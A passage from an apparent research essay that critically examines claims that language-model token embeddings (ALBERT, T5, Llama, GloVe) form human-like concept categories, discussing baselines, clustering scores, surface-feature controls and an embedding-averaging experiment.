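The figures for names are harder to interpret because of how Khatir and Reddy chose the groups. They kept a group only if at least 70% of its tokens were among the 1,000 most common names in some country, so a high share of human names is mostly a result of the filter. They scored each group against every country and labeled it with the highest-scoring one. If the top scores were close, they sometimes used the second highest, because the United States scores well for almost every group. Their table of name groups shows only those with more than 10 members and a country precision above 0.5.

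That last step may matter a lot. The table of place groups has a size limit but no minimum precision, and 5 of its 14 groups score below 0.5.

If we choose the best of many labels, even a random group of names can get a good score. Suppose there are 100 independent labels, each of which covers 20% of all names, and we draw 20 names at random. Each label fits four of them on average. The chance that a particular label fits nine or more is about 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 100 labels does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For a random group of 11 names, the smallest size that Khatir and Reddy's cut-off allows, there is a 69% chance that at least one label fits more than half. For 14 names, the size of the smallest group in their table, the chance is about 21%.

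Chance matches like this are much less likely in larger groups. With the same 100 labels, there is practically no chance that one would fit 68 of 87 random names, as "Spain/Mexico" does. Real countries differ from the example, though. Many share the same names, so there are fewer effectively different labels, and a country like the United States covers so many names that a high score is easy to get. The missing baseline is the score that random sets of ALBERT's name tokens would get after the same filter, choice of label and cut-off. I would guess that the Spanish and Chinese groups score well above it and that some of the small mixed groups don't, but the baseline has to be calculated to confirm this.

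Khatir and colleagues consider recall less relevant because the databases contain far more names than the model's vocabulary and many names belong to several countries. Both points are true, but one could still calculate recall using only the names in the vocabulary. Without recall, we can't tell whether the 30 Chinese surnames are nearly all the Chinese surnames in ALBERT's vocabulary or a small part of them.

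### Social roles and numbers

ALBERT also has a group of 903 tokens about social institutions. No database covers this subject, so Khatir and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to identify the theme of each subgroup. They turned its answers into six classes. GPT-4 then assigned each word to a class or to "Other", and a human annotator corrected its mistakes. Precision ranged from 0.64 for monarchy and aristocracy to 0.84 for the military and law enforcement.

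This is weaker evidence than the names, because the classes came from the groups they were used to test. GPT-4 would have found themes for random subgroups too, although fewer words would have fitted those themes. The annotator corrected GPT-4's labels, and seeing them first may have made the annotator more likely to agree. Khatir and colleagues estimate that this method is as accurate as labelling from scratch. Having people label a sample without seeing GPT-4's answers would test this estimate.

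The groups separate words that a label such as "religion" would combine. "God" and "divinity" are in the same group as words about Christianity, while "Islam", "Judaism" and "Talmud" form a separate group.

For numbers, Khatir and colleagues tested order as well as membership. They call a number x locally ordered if it is among the k nearest neighbours of both x − 1 and x + 1. The score is the share of numbers in a group that are locally ordered.

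| Group in ALBERT | Numbers | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 100 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 100–262 | 115 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 263–300 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 300–400 | 82 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Above 400 | 110 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Years, 1816–2021 | 203 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The scores for k = 1 can't be right under this definition. The numbers 1900 and 1902 can't both be ordered, because the first requires the nearest neighbour of 1901 to be 1900 and the second requires it to be 1902. So no long run of numbers can score much above 0.5, yet the years score 0.86. The code may have counted neighbours differently from the formula. If so, the other columns may also be off by about one neighbour.

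Even so, the order is too strong to be due to chance. If each number's neighbours were picked at random from the group of 115, only about 0.07% of the numbers would be ordered at k = 3. This is also the cleanest of the four results, because nobody had to choose a label after seeing the groups. But it is evidence that the numbers form a sequence, not that they form a category, because a single unbroken chain of numbers could also be perfectly ordered.

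### Categories from psychology

*From Tokens to Thoughts* uses categories that psychologists had fixed decades earlier, which avoids choosing labels after seeing the clusters. It combines data from two studies by Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978). The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and fruit, and include people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category.

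The researchers tested more than 40 models with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters, as well as word2vec and GloVe. They took each item's input embedding, then put the item in the sentence "This is a ___." and took its vector at every layer. They ran k-means on each set of vectors, with as many clusters as there were human categories, and compared the clusters with those categories.

According to the main text, the average AMI was about 0.45 for input embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, at least as high as the scores of models a hundred times its size. Word2vec and GloVe scored close to the best layers of modern models. In OLMo-7B, AMI rose early in training, from near zero after 1,000 steps to about 0.45 after 100,000, and then improved slowly.

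The paper's own appendix gives reason to doubt the figure for input embeddings. It lists AMI scores for the input embeddings of 33 models on each of the three studies. The scores average roughly 0.06, with most below 0.15 and none above 0.29. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scores 0.04, 0.02 and 0.004. Even if the few models missing from the table had perfect scores, the average would still be far below 0.45.

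Some values in the table's NMI column are negative, which is impossible for ordinary NMI. Swapping the NMI and AMI columns wouldn't fix this, because both contain negative values. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports an AMI of around 0.1 for token embeddings, which is much closer to the table than to the text. Until someone repeats the calculation, it seems safest to say that token embeddings agree with these categories more than chance would predict, and to leave open by how much.

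The scores are also for whole items rather than single tokens. An item has an average of 1.65 tokens in BERT and 2.19 in Llama, and the researchers averaged the vectors of each item's tokens. The average of two fragments' embeddings may mean very little. They found no correlation between the number of tokens and their results, but using only single-token items would test the input table more directly.

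#### Fixing the number of clusters

Setting k-means to produce as many clusters as there are human categories makes the clusters about as fine as the categories, so a low AMI can't simply mean that the model divides the same categories further. But this number comes from the human data, and choosing it from the embeddings alone might have given 15 clusters or 200.

The choice of items gives the algorithm an even bigger hint. Every item belongs to one of the categories, so the algorithm never has to separate birds from verbs, fragments and punctuation. In a full vocabulary, "robin" might have more neighbours among first names than among birds. The AMI on 1,049 selected nouns therefore shows how well the embeddings can sort items that people have already chosen, but not that an algorithm would find the category of birds in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Adding several thousand unrelated tokens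 and reporting AMI for a range of cluster numbers would better test whether the clusters match human categories.

#### Choosing the best layer

The 0.55 figure averages each model's highest score across its layers, while input embeddings have only one score per model. Choosing the highest score automatically gives the deeper layers some advantage. If 32 layers were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest would on average be about 0.04 too high. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real bias is probably smaller. The researchers also found that AMI barely changed with the random seed, although this doesn't rule out errors from the choice of items.

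A bias of this size wouldn't explain the whole difference between 0.45 and 0.55. To avoid it, one could simply choose the layer using one of the psychological studies and report that layer's score on the other two.

#### Typical and untypical members

People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. To see whether embeddings reflect this, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". They compared the order of these similarities with the order of people's typicality ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated.

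The correlation was below 0.2 for the input embeddings of most large models. It was between 0.12 and 0.16 on the three studies for Llama 3.1 70B, between 0.25 and 0.38 for BERT-large, and between 0.35 and 0.44 for Word2vec. The text part of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, had the highest correlation, 0.53. The layers that best separated the categories usually had lower correlations than the input embeddings.

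These correlations need some caution because the paper describes the measure inconsistently. According to the main text, it compares items with the category's name, but according to the table captions, it compares them with the centre of a cluster. The captions also say that higher human ratings mean less typical items, in which case a positive correlation would indicate disagreement. Presumably the researchers reversed the scale before calculating the correlations. If the main text is correct, the input embeddings contain only weak information about typicality, so a group could have roughly the right members without having the internal structure of a human category.

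The paper's test doesn't support its broader conclusion that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. The researchers scored each grouping by adding the information needed to state an item's group to the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. Lower scores are better. K-means works by reducing those distances, while the human categories were made without using the embeddings, so the k-means clusters were almost bound to score better, whatever people's concepts are like.

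### What a mismatch means

A low AMI doesn't prove that the groups are meaningless. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argue that researchers are wrong to treat labels as the true groups of a network. The true groups are the ones that produced the links. We know them for artificial networks, because someone built them in, but not for real ones. If the detected groups don't match the labels, there are at least four possible reasons:

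1. The labels have nothing to do with the network's links.
2. The labels and the groups reflect different aspects of the network.
3. The network has no groups.
4. The algorithm failed to find them.

Peel and colleagues say that most researchers assume the fourth. Their main counterexample is a network of friendships among 34 members of a karate club, which split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers often test algorithms by checking whether they recover the factions. But Peel and colleagues found two good solutions when they fitted a simple stochastic block model with two groups. One was close to the factions, while the other divided the club into leaders and followers and fitted the links better. An algorithm that found the second solution would fail the usual test even though it had found a real pattern in the links.

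They also proved that the true groups can't be worked out from the links alone, because different processes with different groups can produce the same network. *Community detection in networks* (2014) compared the groups found by popular algorithms with labelled groups in a collection of real networks, and found that none of the algorithms matched the labels well.

ALBERT's regional groups, which mix people's names with place names, illustrate the second reason. They would score badly against the labels "person" and "place" but score quite well against the label "region", and neither set of labels is the correct one.

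A mismatch with a set of human labels counts against the claim that a model's groups match those labels. Otherwise, the claim would be impossible to test. For example, if a researcher says that the groups reflect everyday categories such as birds and furniture, an AMI of 0.06 with those categories counts against the claim. The groups may still be real and may match other labels, but the researcher then has to name those labels and test them.

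A match with human labels can also mislead. Peel and colleagues mention a network of political blogs that splits clearly into liberal and conservative groups. Many researchers counted finding these two groups as success and overlooked the subgroups inside them. Someone who finds a cluster of first names could likewise overlook any subgroups within it.

### Fairer tests

The most important improvement is to choose the labels before looking at the groups. For names, this means choosing the database, the popularity threshold and a rule for names that occur in several countries. The researcher then scores every group above a certain size, including those that match no label, and reports how much of the vocabulary the matching groups cover.

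With labels in hand, one can also test them directly on the neighbour graph, without finding any communities. Peel and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Divide the nodes by their labels, and calculate how many bits it takes to record the network's links if the chance of a link depends only on the labels of its two ends.
2. Shuffle the labels among the nodes many times and repeat the calculation.
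3. Take as the p-value the share of shuffles that need no more bits than the real labels.

The test was applied to three networks of the same lawyers, based on friendship, shared work and advice, with five attributes of each lawyer. Eleven of the 15 pairs of network and attribute were significant at the 5% level, so several sets of labels were related to each network and none could be treated as the one correct grouping. Among nine networks of malaria genes, only one had links that were related to the genome each gene came from.

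A researcher could shuffle the country labels among all the name tokens to test whether names from the same country tend to be neighbours, regardless of how Louvain groups them. Because the test detects even very weak relations, the number of bits saved is more informative than the p-value.

#### Held-out members

If the labels have to come from the groups, the researcher should choose each label using half of a group's members and score it on the other half. In the earlier example with 100 labels and 20 random names, the best label for the first ten names will typically fit five or six of them, but only about two of the other ten, as expected for a random group. The same split would remove the advantage that Khatir and Reddy's name groups get from the choice of country. A group of 14 surnames leaves only seven for scoring, so averaging over many groups gives more reliable results.

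#### Odd one out

People can also judge groups without labels. A rater sees five random members of a group and one token from outside it, in random order, and picks the one that doesn't belong. A rater who guesses has a one in six chance of being right. If 100 raters each judge a different group, guessing would produce about 17 correct answers, and 25 or more would be good evidence that people see what the members have in common.

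The difficulty of the test depends on the outsider. Almost anyone can tell that "whereas" doesn't belong with five first names. An outsider from a neighbouring group, with similar length and frequency, tests whether the boundary between the groups makes sense. Raters can also see that "horse", "horses" and "horseback" belong together from their spelling, without thinking about their meaning. An outsider with similar spelling, such as "hoarse", makes this harder.

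Raters shouldn't know which groups came from the model. Some questions should use groups of the same size from a Gaussian cloud or random tokens, since people are good at finding connections between unrelated words.

#### Labels written by a language model

Language models make it easy to name thousands of groups, but they will usually find a theme for any list. To make the labels more trustworthy, the researcher should also have the model name random groups and groups from null embeddings, which shows how often it gives a confident label to a group with no real theme. A different rater, who hasn't seen the group, should then use the label to pick the held-out members from a list that also includes outsiders. A label like "common words" will fail this test because it fits the outsiders too.

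Finally, people should independently label a sample of a few hundred tokens before seeing the model's labels. If two people disagree with each other as often as with the model, the model's labels are about as good as theirs. If they agree with each other much more than with the model, the scores based on the model's labels aren't reliable enough to support the category claim.

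## Checking whether spelling, frequency or shared training text explains the groups

First names could form a group because they are names, or because they all start with a capital letter, are about equally common, or tend to follow the same few words. Spelling and frequency can therefore produce groups that look like categories. Shared training text can also produce the same groups in every model, which makes agreement between models weaker evidence that the groups reflect concepts the models use.

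### Capitals, word forms and frequency

A language model receives a token's ID, not its letters, so at the start of training "horse" is as unrelated to "horses" as it is to "Tuesday". If "horse" and "horses" become neighbours, it is because they occur in similar text. Spelling is still worth controlling for, because a group containing only forms of one word is a weaker finding than a group of different animals.

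T5's vocabulary keeps capitals, and Khatir and colleagues found 4,328 words in it with more than one capitalisation. These words account for 8,887 tokens, over a quarter of the 32,000 in the vocabulary. At k = 6, 80% of these tokens shared a community with their variants, and at k = 25, 85% did. Both shares are far higher than chance would produce, since the average community at k = 6 has 3.4 tokens and random tokens would almost never share one. If each word has a community to itself, differences in capitalisation alone could account for about 3,500 of T5's 9,407 communities at k = 6.

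The communities at k = 25 are made up of whole communities from k = 6, so the share couldn't have fallen. This weakens Khatir and colleagues' suggestion that the rise from 80% to 85% shows capitals mattering less for broader concepts.

Capitalization can't explain ALBERT's groups of names and places, because its tokenizer works on lower-case text. Forms of the same word are a bigger problem, since they make up most of ALBERT's groups at small k. Even inside the large group about social institutions, the subgroups at k = 25 were mostly word forms or near-synonyms.

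In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) analysed the embedding tables of 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. In Pythia, the pairs of words that moved closest together between step 20,000 and the end of training were almost all rare technical nouns and their plurals. They suggest that these pairs moved together as a by-product of the model learning what the nouns mean, since a noun and its plural mean nearly the same thing. If so, a group made up of one word's forms is a sign that the model has learned that word, but not that it has learned a category.

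Papadimitriou and Prince found that the distances between token embeddings matched differences in frequency rank more closely as training went on. Their distance measure ignores vector length, so normalising the lengths doesn't remove the effect of frequency from a neighbour graph.

Rarer words also keep traces of their random starting positions. Among the 1,000 most common words, only the top 100 lost all trace of them. The neighbours of the other 900 are therefore partly accidental, even though these words are far from under-trained. Papadimitriou and Prince say that they can't fully separate frequency from other factors. For example, words like "the" and "of" settled early in training, but this could be because they are very frequent or because they are grammatical words.

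### Tests for surface features

One control is to cluster the tokens on spelling alone. We can represent each token by its three-letter sequences, with markers for its start and end, and measure the fraction of their sequences that two tokens share. The tokens "horse" and "horses" share four of the seven sequences that occur in either, for a similarity of 0.57. "Horse" and "hoarse" score 0.38, and "horse" and "mare" score 0. The comparison can also include other surface features, such as capitalization, a leading space, digits, script and token length.

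The researcher then runs the usual pipeline on these similarities and compares the resulting groups with the human categories. If these groups match the categories as well as the embedding groups do, the embedding groups' match is not evidence that the embeddings contain more than surface features. A more direct test is to take only pairs of tokens that share no three-letter sequence and check whether pairs from the same category are in the same community more often than other pairs.

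ALBERT's group of years would do badly on the first comparison. All its members are four-digit numbers from 1816 to 2021, so a spelling method could recover the group almost perfectly. Spelling may not have caused the group, though, because ALBERT receives "1950" as a single ID. We also can't tell from the list of members alone whether the category is "year" or "four-digit number". Four-digit tokens that are rarely years, such as "5000", would help if the vocabulary has them. If they are grouped with other large numbers instead of with the years, "year" is the better label.

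To control for frequency, we instead shuffle each label only among tokens of similar frequency. Suppose the groups were just the common half and the rare half of the vocabulary. Fourteen Japanese surnames would probably all be in the rare half. If we shuffled the surname label over the whole vocabulary, all 14 would land in the same half only about once in 8,192 tries, so their grouping would seem highly significant. If we shuffle the label only among tokens of similar frequency, all 14 land in the rare half every time, so the grouping is no longer significant.

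Another option is to divide the vocabulary into frequency bands and build a separate graph for each. This is easier to explain, but smaller graphs tend to give smaller groups, and the bands split any category with both common and rare members. Either test works best with counts from the model's own training text. Papadimitriou and Prince used counts from C4, a large web corpus, for both of their models because counting words in a large corpus takes a lot of computation.

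The third control is to merge the variants of each word and run the analysis again. "Horse" and "horses", with and without a capital and with and without a leading space, could take up eight tokens. At k = 6, the other seven could fill the neighbour list of any one of them, leaving out other animals even if their embeddings were also close.

It seems best to keep only the most common form of each word rather than average the vectors of all its forms, because the average would include the poorly trained vectors of rare forms. A dictionary is a safer way to identify the forms than a rule that strips word endings, which could merge "universe" and "university". If a group of animals appears at small k once the other forms are removed, those forms were hiding it. If an earlier group breaks up, it probably consisted mostly of forms of the same words.

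Script is harder to control for in a multilingual vocabulary. Cyrillic tokens may group together only because Russian words occur near other Russian words in the training text. We can check whether the Russian word for "horse" is closer to Russian words for other animals than to unrelated Russian words of similar frequency, and whether it is closer to the English "horse" than to other English words.

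### Why prediction alone produces groups

The training text alone may still explain groups that survive these controls. According to the distributional hypothesis, words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *Integrating Approaches to Word Representation* (2021) notes that people traditionally credit the idea to Harris (1954) and that word vectors came to rely on it by using the words near each target word.

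In *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, Shulei Wang proves a version of this for models that predict tokens. The theorem relates the distance between two tokens' embeddings to the difference between the contexts in which the tokens occur. It measures that difference with the Hellinger distance, which compares two probability distributions. As an example, suppose that only the preceding word matters and that there are four possible preceding words:

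| Preceding word | "Tuesday" | "Wednesday" | "Norway" |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| last | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| every | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

For each row, we multiply the two tokens' probabilities and take the square root. The sum of these roots is the overlap, and the Hellinger distance is H = √(1 − overlap). For "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", the overlap is 0.994 and H is 0.08. For "Tuesday" and "Norway", the overlap is 0.22 and H is 0.88. H ranges from 0, for identical contexts, to 1, for contexts with nothing in common. In a real model, each context is a whole passage, so the table would have an enormous number of rows.

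The theorem is

√(1 − exp(−b²D²/8)) − e ≤ H ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²D²/8)) + e, with e = √(ε/p)

where D is the distance between the two embeddings, p is the frequency of the rarer token, and ε is the model's average prediction error. The error is 0 if the model's probabilities exactly match the real ones. The constants b and B limit how quickly the contexts that the model associates with a token change as its embedding moves. If both were 1, tokens at a distance of 1 would have an H of 0.34, and tokens at a distance of 4 would have an H of 0.93, give or take e.

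The proof has three main steps:

1. A model that predicts tokens from contexts also implies, by Bayes' rule, how likely each context is for a given token.
2. Because the model scores tokens with a dot product, the token's embedding controls this implied distribution, and nearby embeddings give similar distributions.
3. If the model predicts well, the implied distributions are close to the real ones.

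If a language model had no prediction error, two tokens would get the same embedding if and only if they occurred in the same contexts. Their meanings would matter only because they affect which contexts the tokens occur in.

#### Common and rare tokens

The error term e grows as tokens get rarer. With a very small prediction error of ε = 0.0001, a token that makes up 1% of the text has e = √(0.0001/0.01) = 0.1, so the theorem is informative. For a token that occurs once in a million, e is √(0.0001/0.000001) = 10. Since H can't exceed 1, the theorem then allows any value of H. Most tokens in a large vocabulary are much closer to the second case.

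Wang also tested the idea on an artificial language whose 48 tokens form 16 groups of three. The tokens in a group occur in exactly the same contexts but with different frequencies. The next token depends on the previous three tokens. A small transformer with tied embeddings learned from 500,000 examples without any information about the groups. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the distance between the groups' embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the difference between their contexts. The match depended strongly on how well the model predicted the next token.

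That is better than the theorem guarantees. The models in the simulation had prediction errors of about 0.07 to 0.14, and a token of average frequency makes up 1/48 of the text, so e is between about 1.9 and 2.6. At that size the theorem guarantees nothing, even in this tiny language, because e allows for the worst case, in which all of the model's error falls on the two tokens being compared. If every token had the same mismatch in contexts, e would be only √(2ε), or around 0.4 to 0.5. The theorem therefore identifies a plausible mechanism, but we can't use it to work out how strong the effect is for a given token in a real model.

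The error term also limits Wang's result that clustering can recover tight, well-separated communities of tokens. The proof holds only if e is smaller than the gaps between the communities, even for the rarest token. If contexts change gradually from one token to the next, as they may for whole numbers, the proof doesn't apply.

### Input tables in untied models

The theorem is about output embeddings. It applies fairly directly to the groups in ALBERT and the original T5, because these models use the same table for input and output embeddings. It doesn't cover the input table in models that use separate tables.

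An untied model's two tables differ in their vectors as well as their neighbour lists. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal in several untied models. Part of that difference is a rotation, which changes the vectors but not their neighbours. When Lopardo and colleagues aligned the two tables of the untied OLMo-1B with the best rotation, the average cosine similarity between a token's two vectors rose from 0.01 to 0.44. An unrestricted linear map raised it to 0.57. The tables therefore share a good deal of structure but are far from rotated copies of each other.

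Papadimitriou and Prince found something similar in Pythia and OLMo. The input and output tables matched measures of meaning and grammar about equally well, but the correlation between their pairwise distances was fairly low, though higher for common words. Groups in an untied input table therefore need a separate explanation from groups in the output table.

*Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) studies how training changes input embeddings when their starting values are very small. In this analysis, a token's embedding first comes to reflect which answers tend to be correct when the token is in the input. Later it also reflects combinations of the answer with one other input token, then with two, and so on. In a model trained to add numbers, the number embeddings first formed a smooth line and later also separated into odd and even.

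They then calculated the same statistics directly from real text, without training a model. Numbers already had an ordered structure, weekdays formed a cycle, and related nouns clustered by category. So for at least some categories, the grouping exists in the text before any model learns from it.

But the training text doesn't fully determine how the embeddings are arranged. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, changing only the random seed could produce a substantially different arrangement. The architecture also mattered. In one set of tasks, the input tokens gave no information about the answer unless all of them were combined, and the researchers varied a setting that limits how many tokens the network can combine. When the limit was too low, the model couldn't learn the task, and the embeddings of all the numbers pointed in the same direction. When they raised it, the model learned the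 task and the embeddings developed a clear structure.

### How far models agree

Khatir and colleagues' neighbour-overlap score is the average share of a token's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. With three neighbours per token (k = 3), it ranges from 0.50 for the largest and smallest ALBERT models to 0.79 for the two largest T5 models. Between architectures, it ranges from 0.55 for ALBERT-XXL and Llama3-3B to 0.66 for Llama3-3B and T5-3B. On average, the models share about 1.5 to 2.4 of each token's three nearest neighbours.

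Variant forms of the same word probably account for some of the agreement between the models. If the three nearest neighbours of "horse" are "horses", "Horse" and "Horses" in both models, the models agree perfectly on that word, but this doesn't show that either one groups animals together. The fall in agreement at larger k is consistent with this explanation. Frequency may add to the overlap, since words that are common in one large collection of English text are usually common in another. Khatir and colleagues could check the first explanation by recalculating the score after merging variants, and the second by reporting the score separately for each frequency band.

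They also conclude that larger models form better concepts, because larger models agree more with the largest model in their family. But every comparison within a family uses that largest model as the reference, so the results could equally mean that models of similar size are similar. The Llama results don't fit either explanation well, since Llama3-70B agrees slightly more with the 1B model (0.57) than with the 3B model (0.56).

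At k = 50, Llama3-70B's agreement with these two models falls to 0.31 and 0.27. Khatir and colleagues suggest that this is because Llama processes text in only one direction. Another possible cause is weight tying. The two small models are tied and Llama3-70B isn't, so the comparison is between tables that resemble output tables and a table used only for input. Llama3-70B's agreement with Llama2-70B, which is also untied, falls only to 0.47. However, that comparison covers 22,430 shared tokens instead of 128,256, and leaving out so many rare tokens could also explain the higher agreement.

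### The mapping score of 0.97

The first version of the paper compared whole communities instead of neighbour lists. For each community in the model with the smaller vocabulary, Khatir and Reddy measured the share of its tokens that appeared together in one community of the other model. They counted the community as mapped if that share was above a threshold. The mapping score is the share of communities that are mapped. They used only tokens in both vocabularies, and in T5 and ALBERT only those that start with a space.

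| Models | Shared tokens | k = 75, threshold 0.5 | k = 75, threshold 0.9 | k = 6, threshold 0.5 | k = 6, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT and GloVe | 25,869 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| T5 and GloVe | 14,861 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| T5 and ALBERT | 5,055 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

Khatir and Reddy call the alignment between T5 and ALBERT at k = 6 near perfect. But ALBERT has 8,626 communities at that level and shares only 5,055 tokens with T5, so many communities would keep just one token after filtering to the shared tokens. A one-token community always falls within a single community of the other model, so it passes every threshold even if the two models group tokens in unrelated ways.

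If the shared tokens were spread at random over ALBERT's communities, we estimate that about 44% of the communities would keep at least one token, and roughly three quarters of those would keep exactly one. These automatic matches alone would give a score of around 0.74 at any threshold. The reported scores are 0.80, 0.79 and 0.79 at thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

At a threshold of 0.5, communities with two shared tokens may also pass automatically, because the best-matching community always contains at least one of the two. The definition requires more than half, but exactly half seems to have been enough. The score drops from 0.97 to 0.86 when the threshold rises to 0.6, and in communities this small, almost the only share that could cause such a drop is exactly one half. If exact halves did count, about 95% of the communities would match automatically, so the score of 0.97 would be barely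 above chance.

The scores for the three pairs of models at k = 6 fit this explanation, because pairs that share fewer tokens have higher scores. Khatir and Reddy instead attribute the difference to architecture and training data.

The overlap in nearest neighbours between T5 and ALBERT is evidence that they have much in common, but the mapping score adds little to it at small k. A better analysis would ignore communities with fewer than three shared tokens. It would also shuffle T5's community labels among the shared tokens many times and report how far the real score exceeds the shuffled scores.

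### GloVe as a baseline

GloVe can help separate the effects of the text from those of the transformer. It fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other (within ten words in the version Khatir and colleagues used), without attention layers or next-token prediction. If GloVe's vectors form the same groups as ALBERT's, a transformer isn't necessary to produce them.

The scores at k = 75 are fairer to compare than those at k = 6. ALBERT has only 133 communities at k = 75, with an average of 38 tokens each that T5 also has, so automatic matches should be rare. At a threshold of 0.5, ALBERT's score is 0.70 with GloVe and 0.61 with T5. GloVe's score is also higher at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the two are almost equal at 0.9. GloVe's smaller communities fit more easily inside ALBERT's, so I wouldn't conclude that GloVe is closer to ALBERT than T5 is. But I see no sign in these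 results that transformers share broad groups that GloVe lacks.

GloVe's groups of names and places are also good. One has 575 tokens, of which 84% are human names, mostly female names common in the United States. Khatir and colleagues judge GloVe's categories to be of lower quality than ALBERT's, but their own figures for places are more mixed:

| Places | GloVe precision (tokens) | ALBERT precision (tokens) |
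|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.67 (522) | 0.80 (240) |
| Japan | 0.69 (16) | 0.74 (19) |
| China | 0.63 (32) | 0.50 (20) |
| Italy | 0.72 (25) | 0.59 (44) |
| France | 0.86 (14) | 0.41 (66) |
| Africa | 0.75 (12) | 0.69 (55) |
| Netherlands | 0.83 (6) | 0.64 (11) |

GloVe has the higher precision in five of these seven rows. Its group is also smaller in four of those five, which can make high precision easier to reach. The table leaves out Spain and the Philippines because Khatir and colleagues list the same GloVe community of 18 tokens under both. That community scores 0.72 as Spain and 0.56 as the Philippines, presumably because many place names occur in both countries. GloVe also matches categories from psychology about as well as the best layers of modern models do.

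Shared text may not explain why Pythia's input embeddings match human ratings of similarity much better than ratings of relatedness. "Car" and "truck" are similar, while "car" and "road" are related but very different things. Papadimitriou and Prince found that Pythia's input embeddings had a correlation of 0.56 with similarity ratings and 0.21 with relatedness ratings. For GloVe, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50.

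So GloVe matches the similarity ratings slightly better than Pythia does, but its vectors also put related words together. A word's nearest neighbours in Pythia should therefore more often be the same kind of thing as the word itself, as a category requires. This difference may come from the training task rather than the transformer. GloVe learns which words occur near each other, and "car" and "road" often do. A model that predicts the next token has to learn which words can fill the same place in a sentence, and "road" can rarely replace "car". A simple word-vector model that uses only one or two words of context might also put words of the same kind closer together than words that are merely related.

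These comparisons also mix up method and text, because GloVe and the transformers learned from different collections. A cleaner experiment would use a model with public training data, such as Pythia or OLMo:

1. Train GloVe on the same text, using the model's own tokenizer.
2. Train the transformer again with a different random seed.
3. Run the same pipeline on all three tables, and compare the original transformer with the retrained one and with GloVe.

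The two transformers differ only in their random seed, so the agreement between their groups is a baseline for judging GloVe. If GloVe's groups agree with the original transformer's just as well, co-occurrence counts can explain the groups. If they agree less, the groups that only the transformers share are worth examining further. Training a large transformer twice is expensive, but a small one is enough for a first test.

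### Does shared text undercut the claim about concepts?

A sceptic can argue that the categories are already in the text. If simple counts from the text arrange weekdays in a cycle and group nouns by category, we learn little about ALBERT by finding the same patterns there. Agreement between models would then be weak evidence too, because they all learned from similar English text and we would expect them to agree.

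Khatir and colleagues hold the opposite view, that a model would acquire concepts by learning from contexts, and they cite the distributional hypothesis as the reason models can form concepts at all. People learn some concepts this way too. Someone who has never been to Norway can learn from sentences that it is a country. The origin of a group also doesn't determine whether the model uses it. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues found that a model that had to compare numbers could readily learn the rule once its embeddings had the ordered structure found in the data.

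I think the sceptic is right that shared training text can explain why models agree on the groups, and that the groups don't reveal anything special to transformers. But the argument supports the claim that the embeddings contain these groups, because a group that follows from the statistics of the text isn't just a product of the clustering algorithm. Whether the model uses the groups remains an open question.

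The important cases for the category claim are pairs of words that appear in similar contexts but differ in meaning, such as "hot" and "cold", and pairs that do the reverse. Spelling variants are an example of the second kind. "Colour" and "color" mean the same thing but occur in different texts, one near "favourite" and the other near "favorite". If embeddings only reflect nearby words, "colour" should be closer to other British spellings than a person would put it. A researcher could collect a few hundred such spelling pairs and check whether a transformer places them closer together than GloVe does when both learn from the same text.

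## Changing the embeddings to see whether the model uses the groups

Token embeddings could form stable groups that match human categories without those groups affecting the model's outputs. Two models could have the same embedding table while only one of them relied on the groups. To test directly whether a model uses the groups, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the outputs change.

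We can write a token's embedding as the average of its community plus a remainder, and changing each part tests something different. For "Paris", the average holds what the cities in its community have in common, and the remainder holds what distinguishes Paris from Rome. If a model uses the groups, changing the average while keeping the remainder should change its outputs in a predictable way. If removing the remainder while keeping the average doesn't change the outputs on a task, the model doesn't need the remainder for that task, but it may not need the average either.

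### Giving every token its community's average

Khatir and colleagues replaced each token embedding in ALBERT's base version with the average embedding of its community, so that "James", "John" and "Alex" would all have the same vector. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a particular task) and compared it with an unaltered ALBERT fine-tuned the same way. The altered model did better on 14 of the 17 scores and worse on the other three.

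The table shows six of them. The last two columns describe the standard validation sets, which are presumably the ones used here. The final column gives the accuracy of a model that always picks the most common answer.

| Task | Unaltered | Averaged | Validation examples | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.827 | 0.849 | 9,815 | 0.354 |
| RTE | 0.765 | 0.783 | 277 | 0.527 |
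| CB | 0.512 | 0.478 | 56 | 0.500 |
| BoolQ | 0.622 | 0.621 | 3,270 | 0.622 |
| WNLI | 0.549 | 0.563 | 71 | 0.563 |
| WSC | 0.528 | 0.634 | 104 | 0.635 |

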